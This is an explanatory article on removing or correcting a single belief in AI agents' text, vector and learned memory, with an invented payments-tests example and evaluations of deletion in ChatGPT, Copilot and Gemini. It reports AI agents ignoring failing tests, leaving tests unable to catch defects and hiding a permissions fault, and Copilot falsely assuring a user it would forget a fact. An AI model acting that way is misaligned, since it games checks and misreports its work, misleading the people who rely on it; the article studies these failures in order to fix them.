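# Deleting or correcting one belief in an AI agent's text, vector and learned memory

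## What it takes for an agent to stop holding one belief

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It receives a task, calls programs such as a terminal or a web browser, reads what they return and chooses its next step. The model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and each new session starts with that window empty. Agent memory is whatever carries information from one session to the next, including notes, databases and sometimes changes to the model itself.

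Some of what an agent retains is private, some goes out of date, and some was never true. "Belief" here means any fact or conclusion that an agent retains and that can affect what it later says or does; the word implies nothing about an inner life. Researchers have studied adding beliefs far more than removing them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorted 435 works on long-running agents by the operations that each one touches on. Retrieval came up in 269, writing in 200, forgetting in 66, and rollback, which means undoing the decisions that a bad entry caused, in 27.

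### The memory loop

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop as two functions. In words:

action = policy(input, read(memory, input), goals)

new memory = update(memory, input, action, feedback, reward)

The policy is the language model. At each step it gets an input, such as a user's message or the output of a test run, along with whatever the read function fetches from memory, and it acts. The update function then changes the memory. Besides appending new entries, it may shorten old ones, merge duplicates, settle contradictions or discard entries. Consolidation is the part of the update that turns many entries into fewer, more general ones. In Du's example, an agent sees a user correct a date format three times and ends up storing a single preference.

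A record is one stored item. A source record holds something the agent received, such as a message or a tool result. A derived record is one the agent wrote from other records, such as a summary or an extracted fact. Consolidation also makes deletion hard, because someone who deletes a source record after consolidation has run may leave the belief untouched in everything derived from it.

The loop also reinforces itself, because an agent that has dismissed a test stops looking at its results, learns nothing more about it, and leaves it out of its reports. The next week's summary then draws on those reports.

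### Text files, vector stores and weights

Surveys divide agent memory in several ways. *Learning to Remember* (2026) separates memory outside a model's parameters from memory inside them, and *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) adds a latent form, which sits in the model's hidden states. For deleting one belief, the useful division is by what there is to delete. Text memory has a line and vector memory has a row, but learned memory has no particular item to delete.

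Text files are the simplest case. The agent writes notes in ordinary language and loads them into its context window in later sessions, so a person can open the file and read the same words the model will process.

A vector store keeps each record alongside an embedding, a list of numbers (often hundreds or thousands of them) that a trained model computes from the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When the agent searches, the store embeds the query as well and returns the records nearest to it. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

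cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of the vector. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 means the two vectors point the same way. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0.

A vector store typically returns only the top few matches, so a record missing from the results may still be in the store. For example, it may have ranked sixth when the search returned only five. Near-duplicates, which are records that state the same belief in different words, have separate rows and embeddings. Deleting one leaves the other in place and may move it up the ranking. As Du points out, a vector store can find what is most similar but not what caused what, so similarity search is a poor tool for finding the consequences of a belief.

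Trained weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Parametric memory is what a model retains in them, either in the shared weights that serve every user or in an added module such as an adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the main model stays fixed. Unlike a database, the weights have no separate record for each belief. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that nobody can cleanly locate and delete one piece of information in a model's parameters. A developer can instead remove an example from the training data and train a new model.

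### A coding agent that ignores its payments tests

The following case is invented. A coding agent looks after the software of an online shop. One Monday it runs the payments tests three times, and three times they fail, because a network fault has cut the test machine off from the bank's practice server. The agent has no information about the fault. It concludes: "the payments tests are unreliable; ignore their failures". A month later the conclusion sits in six places:

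- a line in the agent's notes file, in those words;
- a vector entry that reads "payment test suite is flaky, safe to skip";
- a second vector entry that reads "red payments runs usually mean nothing";
- a weekly summary that lists payments under known noise;
- a release checklist that requires every test to pass "except payments";
- an adapter that the team trained on the agent's logs, in which the agent passes over payments failures again and again.

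The logs of Monday's three runs survive as well, and they are accurate. The tests did fail.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) created a similar situation. They gave agents ten sessions of honest maintenance in which the code was right and its test was out of date, so the right fix was to change the test. The agents kept their own notes. The researchers then used fifty cases in which the test was right and a safeguard in the code was faulty. With its notes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 left the test unable to catch the defect in 82% of episodes, compared with 3% without memory. One of the faults gave administrator rights to an unknown role. Across five models, agents with notes hid that fault in 33 of 60 episodes, and agents without memory hid it in none of 15. The notes were correct for the sessions in which the agents wrote them and caused harm when applied to different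 cases, whereas the payments belief is wrong from the start.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left thirteen coding agents on a simulated island for thirty hours, with text files as their only lasting memory. One agent recorded the false belief that its command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. In later trials it was among the weakest tower builders in the group. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief from both of its memory files, its towers became significantly taller. This is about the most favourable case for deletion, because the belief was recorded in two readable files and the model's weights had never changed.

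Agents sometimes find such errors unaided, but not reliably. Another agent on the island had noted that a rock could not be placed, then tried again from a greater height and succeeded. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on real repository histories, looked at 76 tasks that an agent without memory had solved in all three attempts. It manually inspected failed attempts by agents with memory and traced 115 failures to what they had retained. The agents tended to take a remembered solution as given, and some kept to it despite conflicting evidence.

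### Deletion, correction and suppression

Deletion removes a belief so that it no longer affects the agent. In the example, somebody clears the belief from all six places, and the agent then treats the next payments failure like any other.

Correction replaces the belief with a new one for the agent to act on, such as "Monday's payments failures came from a network fault; treat failures as real." Unlike deletion, it supplies a reason. But Ding and colleagues observe that memory systems tend to change only the fact itself, leaving conclusions drawn from the old one in place. If the team corrects the note but overlooks the checklist, what the agent does on release day depends on which of the two it loads.

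Suppression stops a belief from being shown or used while it remains stored. The team might archive the vector entries, lower their rank, or instruct the agent to disregard them. The literature does not consistently distinguish suppression from deletion. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates "forgetting", which lowers the chance of retrieval, from "deleting", yet its examples of deletion include a system that only suppresses old revisions, keeping them all but leaving them out of normal searches. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem with trained weights. Unlearning means changing weights so that the model behaves as if it had not learned something, but much of what is called unlearning only makes certain outputs less likely.

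Suppression is cheap and easy to reverse. Whether it is good enough depends on why the belief has to go.

### Secrets and false conclusions

Suppose the agent's memory also holds a secret, such as the name of a firm that the shop plans to buy. The aim is then to prevent anyone from recovering the name from what is left, and deleting the message that disclosed it may not be enough. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition. A deletion succeeds only if it removes every message that states the secret outright and at least one message from every sufficient set, which is a minimal combination of other messages that together imply the secret. For example, one message might mention a company, another might show who owns it, and a third, about a dinner booking, might reveal whom that owner is married to.

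Their benchmark contains 456 such secrets, with about sixteen sufficient sets each. The researchers first deleted only the disclosures and whatever the system had derived from them. In a plain vector store of single messages, models using the store's own search could then recover 57% to 60% of the secrets, down from over 90%. Given the surviving evidence directly, the same models recovered 96% to 99%. On average, removing three well-chosen messages per secret would have been enough to prevent recovery.

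A false conclusion needs different treatment from a secret. Under the condition for secrets, the team would have to delete Monday's logs, even though they are true and an engineer may need them to trace the network fault. The error is in the inference, so the usual remedy is to add information, in this case a record of the outage. This would not work for a secret, because a record that names it discloses it again. It also does no harm if people can find out that the agent once distrusted the payments tests, as long as that conclusion no longer affects what the agent does.

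In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) make a related distinction for personal data. Deletion as confidentiality requires that deleted data be secret, which they find too strict for systems where people share things. Deletion as control allows data to be used freely before deletion and imposes its requirement only afterwards. Removing a false conclusion from an agent's memory calls for something like this second standard.

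A false conclusion does, however, have to stay deleted. If the team clears all six places but leaves the three logs without an explanation, the next round of consolidation can produce the same sentence from them again. Experiments by Liang and colleagues suggest that this risk varies a good deal between models. They also gave agents raw transcripts of the maintenance sessions instead of notes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the transcripts alone raised the rate of hidden defects from 11% to 45%, so the source records were enough to bring the behaviour back. The transcripts caused no such increase for Sonnet 5.

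Logicians study this problem as belief revision. In the dominant model, AGM, a set of beliefs contains everything that follows from it, so removing one sentence can require removing others that would imply it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes a disputed feature of that model, the recovery postulate, under which removing a belief and then putting it back restores all the original beliefs. The postulate fails for belief bases, which are collections of sentences without all their consequences. An agent's store is much closer to a base, so if the payments tests turn out to be unreliable after all, restoring the note will not restore the checklist exception that was removed with it.

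### Four questions for every case

The same questions apply whether the belief sits in a file, a database or a set of weights.

1. **Where does the agent hold the belief?** The payments conclusion has six locations, and only one of them contains the original wording.
2. **What did the agent derive from it?** A record together with everything derived from it, directly or through other records, is its closure. Finding the closure takes provenance, a recorded history of which records each derived record came from, and many systems keep none.
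3. **What else goes with it?** The weekly summary covers other work, and the adapter contains a month of useful habits. Losses can be hard to foresee: when Cloos and colleagues erased one throwing technique from an agent's files, the agent needed 19 minutes in place of 60 seconds to land a block on a high platform, but it got more objects up there overall.
4. **What would show that it is gone?** Whatever still carries the belief after somebody has reported the deletion as done is residue, and kinds of evidence differ in how much residue they can detect.

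### What counts as evidence

The table runs from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest, judged by how much residue each can rule out.

| Evidence | In the payments example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion receipt | The software reports "entry deleted" | Every other copy |
| Inspection of the store | Someone reads the notes, vector entries, summary and checklist | Unexpected wording; anything in the adapter |
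| Behavioural test | The agent prepares a release while a payments test fails, and someone watches what it does | Beliefs that appear only in other situations |
| Never-exposed control | A matched agent that never saw Monday's failures takes the same test | Whatever the chosen tests do not probe |
| Proof about the procedure | An auditor verifies that the team retrained the adapter without the logs at issue | Copies outside the procedure; the same conclusion drawn afresh |

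Inspecting an agent's memory can miss information that the agent can still reconstruct. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, stored the parts of a secret code in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. A search for the whole code would have found nothing, because no record contained it, but three small language models still rebuilt it exactly in 62% to 99% of cases. Reading notes for dangerous content also has limits. Liang and colleagues rated how far agents' notes on permissions overstated what the user had allowed, and the ratings did not consistently predict how often the agents acted unsafely.

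A behavioural test questions the agent rather than inspecting its storage, and it can miss a belief that is still there. Zhang and colleagues' results show that the search can miss evidence that another query would find. In Saleh and colleagues' tests, the models sometimes gave the secret in full, but the scoring program recorded a failure because the answer was in the wrong field of the reply.

A bad result is also ambiguous. An agent might ignore a failing payments test because its model is careless about tests in general, not because it still holds the deleted belief. Comparing it with an agent that never received the belief distinguishes the two explanations. Saleh and colleagues ran each case twice, once with an agent that received a secret and then had the source record deleted, and once with a matched control that never received the secret. Although the benchmark had verified the deletion,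 one direct question recovered the secret from the exposed agent in roughly two thirds of cases and from the control in none.

The same standard appears in cryptography. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, require that deletion leave a system in exactly or very nearly the state it would have reached without ever receiving the data. A fair control is harder to build for the payments belief, because someone would have to replay a month of work without Monday's failures. If the aim is to correct the belief, the right comparison is an agent that saw the failures and the explanation together.

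Behavioural comparisons only sample what an agent does, whereas a proof would cover everything. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that a model's owner cannot prove unlearning by pointing to the final parameters and must give auditable evidence that the right procedure ran. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) provides a protocol in which a server proves cryptographically that it carried out the unlearning and that the new training set lacks the deleted item. The protocol works for linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks.

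Such a proof doesn't rule out copies elsewhere. Garg and colleagues note that in general no operator can prove deletion to a user, because a dishonest one could have kept a secret copy. The proof also doesn't prevent the model from reaching the same belief later. An agent whose adapter was provably never trained on the old logs can still open Monday's three test runs, find three failures and no explanation, and decide that the payments tests are unreliable.

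## Editing a line in a plain-text memory file

Three of the six places that hold the payments belief are ordinary text: the line in the notes file, the weekly summary and the release checklist. Suppose the team keeps all three in Claude Managed Agents, a service where developers run agents built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic added file-based memory to the service as a public beta in April 2026. The launch post, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, says Anthropic chose files because agents use memory best when it builds on tools they already use.

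### How a memory store works

A memory store is a collection of text documents. When a developer attaches one to a session, it appears as a directory in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the agent reads and writes these documents with the same tools it uses for other files. The service also adds a short description of each store to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every session. One session can have up to eight stores, each with up to 10,000 documents, and a developer can make a store read-only for the agent.

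People can list, open, create and delete the same documents through a web console or a programming interface, and can change a document's text or path. Every change by an agent or a person produces a version, a snapshot of the document that later edits do not alter. The log also records who made the change and when, so a developer can trace a note to the agent and session that wrote it. There is no restore command, so to roll back, someone opens an earlier version and writes its text into the document again, which creates another version.

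### Finding the line and its paraphrases

A session that has opened the notes file has the line in its context window and could copy it into another document during the team's search. Developers cannot detach a store from a running session, so the team lets the current sessions finish before searching.

A search for "payments tests are unreliable" finds only the line in the notes, missing the summary's entry under known noise and the checklist's "except payments". Searching for the subject of the belief works better than searching for its wording. "Payments" finds those two entries as well, along with many harmless lines that someone has to read. The team would also try "bank", "checkout", "flaky", "skip" and "noise". The service's list function filters by path, not content, so the practical method is a text search over the whole directory. Path filters can also leave out relevant files.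 For example, a listing of the folder "notes" does not include a folder called "notes-archive".

The version history identifies the session that wrote the original line, so the team can check what else that session wrote. It does not record what a later session read before writing the weekly summary, but that session's event log includes both the agent's reads and its writes. If a session opened the notes file and then edited the checklist, the checklist may well derive from the notes, though an agent can open a file without using anything in it.

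### What a complete reading can establish

If someone reads every document and finds no trace of the belief, then no document states it at that moment in a form the reader recognises. This is better evidence than vector or learned memory allows, because the reader sees the same words the model will process.

A reader can still miss text that implies the belief without stating it. The agent might have saved a command that runs the test suite without the payments tests, or a checklist that names five groups of tests that must pass and omits payments. Neither contains a false sentence, and a search for "payments" would not find the checklist. The belief can also be outside the store's files. A developer can give a store a description and attach up to 4,096 characters of instructions for a session, and the model receives both.

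Reading everything also takes time, and stores vary widely in size. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) includes an experiment in which models played the video game Pokémon Red and kept their own notes. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026), the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 413 files in 225 folders after about 10,000 steps, containing about 978,000 characters. Claude Fable 5 had ten files with about 43,400 characters. (A Chinese report on the same work, 杨's *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026), gives nine files.) At six characters to a word and 250 words a minute, a person would need about eleven hours to read the larger set and half an hour for the smaller one.

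The experiment did not test whether having fewer files makes errors easier to find. It compared notes from two different models and measured progress in the game, where Sonnet 3.7 earned one badge and Fable 5 earned four. The nearest evidence is 杨's report that Sonnet 3.7 spent much of its later effort searching its own files. How the files are organized may also matter. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that on 25 questions about a company's documents, Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with both a search tool and a wiki of linked pages, and 53% with search alone. The wiki brought no clear gain on a task where a single document usually held the answer. These questions tested only whether the agent could find information, so they don't show whether it could notice that a note was wrong.

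Anthropic's report includes one case of a wrong note. While playing a game, Claude recorded the wrong location for a building near a cave called Mt. Moon, so it misjudged its own position and kept retracing its steps. Anthropic then ran "dreaming", a process that reviews an agent's memory between sessions. The process compared the notes with the original game log, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected notes, Claude got through the cave and reached the next city, while the run that kept the wrong notes never did, according to InternetUA.

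The same method would probably fail on the payments belief. The game log contradicted the note about the building, but Monday's logs show three failures, which is consistent with the note about the tests. Finding the error requires a record of the network fault, which somebody has to supply.

### Erase, replace or contradict

The team can erase the line, replace it, or leave it in place and add a newer note that contradicts it.

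Erasing a line is right for a secret, but here it would leave Monday's failures unexplained, so the agent could form the payments belief again. Replacing the line puts the explanation where the agent will look the next time payments tests come up.

Adding a note takes the least work and destroys nothing, but the agent then reads both the old statement and the new one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Turowski (2026) measured how much an obsolete statement reduces accuracy. Two small open models answered questions from sets of four statements that included the current answer. When the other statements were unrelated to the question, both models were right every time. Replacing one unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the answer lowered accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where this change turned a right answer into a wrong one,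 the model gave the obsolete value. The larger model lost much less accuracy, so the loss may be smaller still for the models that run commercial agents.

Repeated corrections reduce accuracy when the old values stay in memory. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that models' accuracy at retrieving the latest value falls log-linearly as similar older values accumulate before it, so each doubling of the number of older values lowers accuracy by about the same amount. A memory that only grows can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts had reversed. An agent that only appended to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

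The newer note could also tell the agent to ignore the old line. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow such requests, using ICF-Bench, a set of 2,000 multi-turn conversations. It calls this ability in-context forgetting, which means ignoring some of the text in the context while still using the rest, with no change to the model's weights. Models did well when a conversation contained nothing to forget but struggled considerably when there was something to forget. Models that were better at remembering were not better at forgetting to the same degree, so a good score on a memory test does not show that a model will obey "ignore the line above". Longer conversations helped in some scenarios, hurt in others, and sometimes made little difference, so shortening the file is not a reliable fix either.

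### When the new note only implies the correction

Suppose the new note reads "the bank's practice server was unreachable on 2 November" and does not mention the tests. A careful reader would infer that Monday's failures were not the tests' fault. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 scenarios that involve this sort of inference. In each one, a later message makes an earlier belief invalid, but no message says so.

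Half the scenarios concern a single attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as when a user who cycles to work every day months later mentions a broken leg. The outage note is of the second kind, because it describes a server but undermines a belief about tests.

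A language model wrote each pair of messages, a second check filtered out pairs in which the contradiction was too obvious, and human experts reviewed and edited the results. The researchers expanded each message into a conversation and placed both among unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens in all (a token is a word or part of a word). They then gave each system three kinds of request. The first is a direct question about whether the old belief still holds. The second is based on the old belief, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary task, such as planning this week's commute, that the system will get wrong if it relies on the old belief.

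Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models, with 55.2% overall. Its results varied a great deal with the kind of request:

| Request | Same attribute | Linked attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the old belief | 92% | 69% |
| Ordinary task that depends on the new state | 71% | 55% |
| Request that takes the old belief for granted | 30% | 14% |

Most other systems scored far lower. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 15.7%, and four of the five memory products tested stayed below 10%. Chao and colleagues examined the fifth, LightMem, more closely. When new evidence arrived, LightMem retrieved the matching old entry in its top three results 60.5% of the time, but it judged only 3.3% of those old entries to need an update. Without an update, both versions stayed in memory, and the model could base its answer on either one.

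When new information arrives, CUPMEM, the same paper's prototype, decides whether to keep each older entry that might be affected, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the present state as unknown. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the gain came mostly from direct questions and false premises. On ordinary tasks CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, well short of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an agent can have up-to-date records and still fail to act on them.

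Replacing the line is therefore the best choice for the payments belief, and the new text should state the cause and what to do from now on.

### Making the edit

The programming interface updates a document by replacing its full text, so an edit to one line can erase something an agent added after the team read the document. To prevent this, the team sends the edit with a hash of the text it started from. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. The service applies the edit only if the stored document still has the same hash. If not, the team reads the document again and repeats the edit on the current text.

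Then someone compares the new version with the one before it. For the notes file the difference should be this:

```
- The payments tests are unreliable; ignore their failures.
+ Treat payments test failures as real. The three failures on
+ 2 November 2026 came from a network fault that cut off the
+ bank's practice server.
```

If the edit changed any other line by accident, the team can copy that line back from the old version. The full date is worth including in the note, because an agent that reads "Monday" next month will take it to mean a different day. The summary and the checklist need to be edited separately. In the checklist, the words "except payments" have to be deleted, because adding an explanation underneath would leave the exception in force.

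### Old versions keep the removed text

The old line stays in the version history after the edit. Each version contains the whole document, so if the agent added to its notes on twenty different days after that Monday, at least twenty versions include the line. Deleting the document does not remove those versions, because they belong to the store.

Anthropic retains versions for 30 days after they are written, but it keeps the recent versions of a live file regardless of age. If the team edits one line in a file that rarely changes, the old wording can therefore stay in the history indefinitely. The 30-day limit does apply if the team deletes the whole file.

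For the payments belief, the old versions are mostly harmless because the agent works with the current text in its directory. They are also useful to anyone investigating what went wrong. But if a colleague later restores the notes from October to November to undo an unrelated mistake, the payments line comes back too.

After an edit, anyone with access to the history can still read a secret in the old version. The service's redaction feature removes that version's content but keeps the record of who changed what and when. Redaction does not work on the current version of a live document, so the team has to edit the document first and then redact every earlier version that contains the secret. With Anthropic's separate *Memory tool*, the files sit on the developer's own infrastructure, so what survives an edit depends on the developer's backups.

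The old line also remains in the transcript of every session that opened the notes file, until the developer deletes that transcript. Dreaming leaves the old line in the original store, because it writes its results to a new one. Archiving the original store makes it read-only and stops anyone from attaching it to a new session, but this only suppresses the text. Deleting the store removes its documents and all their versions.

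### Testing in a fresh session

The test has to run in a new session, because an old one may still have the line in its context. The team should attach the memory store read-only. Otherwise the agent may save notes on the test, and a planted failure could give it another false belief about payments.

The three kinds of request in STALE suggest ways to test the edit. Asking the agent whether the payments tests are reliable is the easiest check but the least informative, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much lower on ordinary tasks than on direct questions. A better check is to plant a real fault in the payments code and have the agent prepare a release. A request that assumes the old belief, such as "payments failures are just noise, so go ahead", is the hardest to pass, but a failure is difficult to interpret because the agent may be deferring to the person who wrote the request rather than relying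 on its memory.

Asking "are you sure?" afterwards does not replace a second test. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which examines how memory biases a model's answers, a similar question lowered average performance in all four memory set-ups, by 9.9% to 27.7%. It tended to reinforce answers that the memory had already influenced.

The release test is much more informative if the team also runs the same task in two other setups. In the first, the agent uses a separate store containing the old versions of the three files. If it still stops the release, the test cannot detect the belief, and passing it means little. In the second, the agent has no store. If it ignores the failure there too, the cause is the model's general habits or something outside the files. Agents vary from run to run, so each setup needs several runs.

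The team should run these tests with the vector entries and the adapter disconnected, then again with everything connected. If the agent stops the release in the first run but lets it through in the second, the text files are no longer the problem, and the belief is still active in the vector database or the adapter's weights.

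## Deleting one message in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and tracing what was written from it

The payments team can open every document its agent loads, compare versions and test the result. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini also carry information from one conversation to the next, but their users see it mostly through a settings page and can delete only what that page offers.

### What users can delete in late 2026

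Of the three, only Gemini lets a user delete a single message. Ohrimenko (2026) notes in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that ChatGPT users can remove a message only by deleting the whole conversation. Copilot users can delete whole conversations and individual saved memories. A saved memory is a short statement about the user, such as "is vegetarian", which the assistant stores separately from the conversation it came from. ChatGPT and Gemini also keep a memory summary, an overview of the user that changes with new conversations.

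The assistants store chats and the memories made from them separately, so deleting one often leaves the other. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the saved memory leaves every mention in past chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the places a user may have to clear to remove one fact: saved memories, the summary, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The summary can omit details that ChatGPT can still use, so reading it is not enough to find everything. Its "Don't mention this again" option is a form of suppression, which makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less often but leaves the source in place. Turning memory off also leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns it on again.

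A deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with some exceptions. OpenAI gives no such limit for the summary. It says only that deletions and memory updates can take time to propagate, so users can't tell how long a summary may outlast a deleted chat. Two other 30-day limits don't cover this case. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, and when a user turns off "Reference chat history", it schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days.

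Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work accounts, also separates saved memories from chats. Saved memories remain until the user deletes them in settings, even if the chat that produced them is gone. Switching the feature off only stops Copilot from applying them. In the consumer version, turning memory off also leaves existing memories in place, and a separate button deletes them all.

Google began rolling out Gemini's memory summary in November 2026. The summary sorts personal details into categories such as work, relationships and interests, and users can edit or remove entries and view a history of changes (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, 2026). Google officially limits it to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge could also open it from a free account abroad. Editing the summary is not enough to stop Gemini from drawing on a past chat; users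 have to delete the chat itself (Google, *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026). If a human reviewer has already read the chat, Google keeps a copy, disconnected from the user's account, for up to three years.

Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, tried the new control on a harmless fact. Ellis had told Gemini in Afrikaans about owning two cats, and the fact appeared in the summary in English. After Ellis typed a request to remove it, Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it retained the fact that Ellis had changed something about cats. If the deleted fact had concerned a medical condition, what Gemini retained would itself be a disclosure.

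### Three facts that came back

In August 2026 Ohrimenko tried to make each assistant forget something. With ChatGPT, the user shared a fact and then asked ChatGPT in the same chat to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. This is the mildest of the three failures, because the user had only asked ChatGPT to forget the fact and the original message was still in the conversation.

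A Microsoft 365 Copilot user removed a sensitive fact from the saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information, but later referred to it again. The saved memory was gone, but the fact was still in the chat history.

In the Gemini test, a user mentioned living in Paris and asked whether there was a river nearby, whether swimming was allowed, and which museums to visit. The user then deleted every message that named the city, including Gemini's own replies. The conversation still contained a warning against swimming in the Seine and a list of museums that included the Louvre and the Musée d'Orsay. When the user next asked for help with a job application that included a question about the applicant's preferred city, Gemini answered Paris. The test took place outside France, so Gemini could not have gotten this from the user's location.

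Each of these is a single conversation, so they show that deleted facts can return but not how often. The Gemini case is the most useful for anyone designing a memory system. The user did what a careful person would do, searching for the fact by name and deleting every match, but the assistant's answers to other questions still revealed it.

### Tainted messages and the dependence set

Ohrimenko's remedy starts from a record of what the model had in its context when it wrote each reply. Write context(r) for the set of messages that the model received before writing reply r, including the user's latest message. A message m taints a reply r if m was in context(r), or if m was in the context of some earlier reply that was in the context of r, and so on through any number of steps. The dependence set of m is m together with every reply it tainted:

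Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(r), for every reply r with m in context(r)

To delete m, the system removes Dep(m) from the history and keeps everything else. Dep(m) is the closure of m, as defined earlier, with the context as provenance.

Ohrimenko works through a conversation of eight messages in which the odd numbers are the user's and the even numbers are the model's. Message 1 is "I live in Paris" and message 2 acknowledges it. Suppose the model received only message 1 before writing message 2, messages 1 and 3 before message 4, message 5 alone before message 6, and messages 1 and 7 before message 8. An arrow from one number to another means that the model had the first message in its context when it wrote the second:

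```
1 → 2
1 → 4     3 → 4
5 → 6
1 → 8     7 → 8
```

The arrows from 1 lead to 2, 4 and 8, which have no outgoing arrows, so Dep(1) = {1, 2, 4, 8}. A search for "Paris" would have found only messages 1 and 2, although 4 and 8 both let a reader work out where the user lives. Messages 3, 5, 6 and 7 remain.

Message 6 survives only because the model wrote it without seeing message 1. If the model had received the whole conversation each time, as chat assistants commonly do while it fits, message 1 would have tainted every reply. Sending only the most recent messages does not help. If the model writes each reply with the previous exchange in context, each reply taints the next, and deleting an early message also removes every later reply. Facts can spread the same way. Message 1 may have dropped out of the context by the time the model writes message 8, but if message 4 is still there, the model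 can repeat the city from it.

DeLLM, the system Ohrimenko built, therefore chooses a small context for every reply. It stores all messages in a database with embeddings and treats each question as a new session for the model. It retrieves at most five past messages whose cosine similarity to the question is above 0.25 and passes them to the model with the question. It then saves the exchange and adds an arrow from every message in the context to the new reply. For a deletion request, it finds the matching messages, follows the arrows and removes everything it reaches. It does not save the request itself, which avoids the kind of leftover that Ellis found in Gemini.

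The definition lets a system mark messages as unavailable to the model instead of physically erasing them. That would be enough for the payments belief. For a secret, the store would have to erase the messages, or encrypt them along the same arrows and destroy the keys.

### How well it worked

Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with a model that had no memory and with an agent that kept the full conversation and was told to remove things on request. All three ran on two small OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5-nano, and another language model judged the answers.

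One dataset, Persona Facts, has 100 invented people. Each made ten statements about themselves and later asked the system to forget one. The system then answered four questions, one about the forgotten fact and three about other facts. The other dataset, TOFU, consists of facts about fictitious authors. The user shared 440 facts about 22 authors, then asked the system to forget the 40 about two of them. The table gives the percentage of questions about the forgotten facts that each system answered correctly, so a low figure after deletion is good.

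| Model and system | TOFU before | TOFU after | Persona Facts before | Persona Facts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano, no memory | 32.5 | 32.5 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-nano, full conversation | 75 | 70 | 100 | 96 |
| gpt-4.1-nano, DeLLM | 95 | 27.5 | 100 | 2.5 |
| gpt-5-nano, no memory | 35 | 35 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| gpt-5-nano, full conversation | 89 | 95 | 100 | 98.5 |
| gpt-5-nano, DeLLM | 92.5 | 37.5 | 100 | 2.5 |

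The model without memory is close to a control that never saw the facts, though it got about a third of the TOFU questions right by guessing. In every case, DeLLM came within 2.5 points of that model or did better. On TOFU, 2.5 points is one question out of 40. The agent with the full conversation hardly forgot anything. With gpt-5-nano, it answered more of the TOFU questions after the user had asked it to forget, perhaps because each request repeated the fact and moved it closer to the question.

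With its small context, DeLLM did modestly worse than a model given the full conversation on 100 human conversations from a test called Deep Memory Retrieval. It answered 79% of questions with gpt-4.1-nano, compared with 84% for the full conversation, and 69% compared with 76% with gpt-5-nano. On TOFU, where the history was much longer, DeLLM did better with both models.

Ohrimenko also used 20 of the invented people to test the alternative of deleting every message similar enough to the fact. At a similarity threshold of 0.2, the system still answered 9% of questions about the forgotten facts, and its accuracy on the facts it should keep fell from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM's deletion required a threshold of 0.1, which reduced accuracy on the kept facts to 25.8%. No single threshold suits all data. At 0.4, the system could still answer about half the questions about forgotten Persona Facts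 but only 18% of those on Deep Memory Retrieval.

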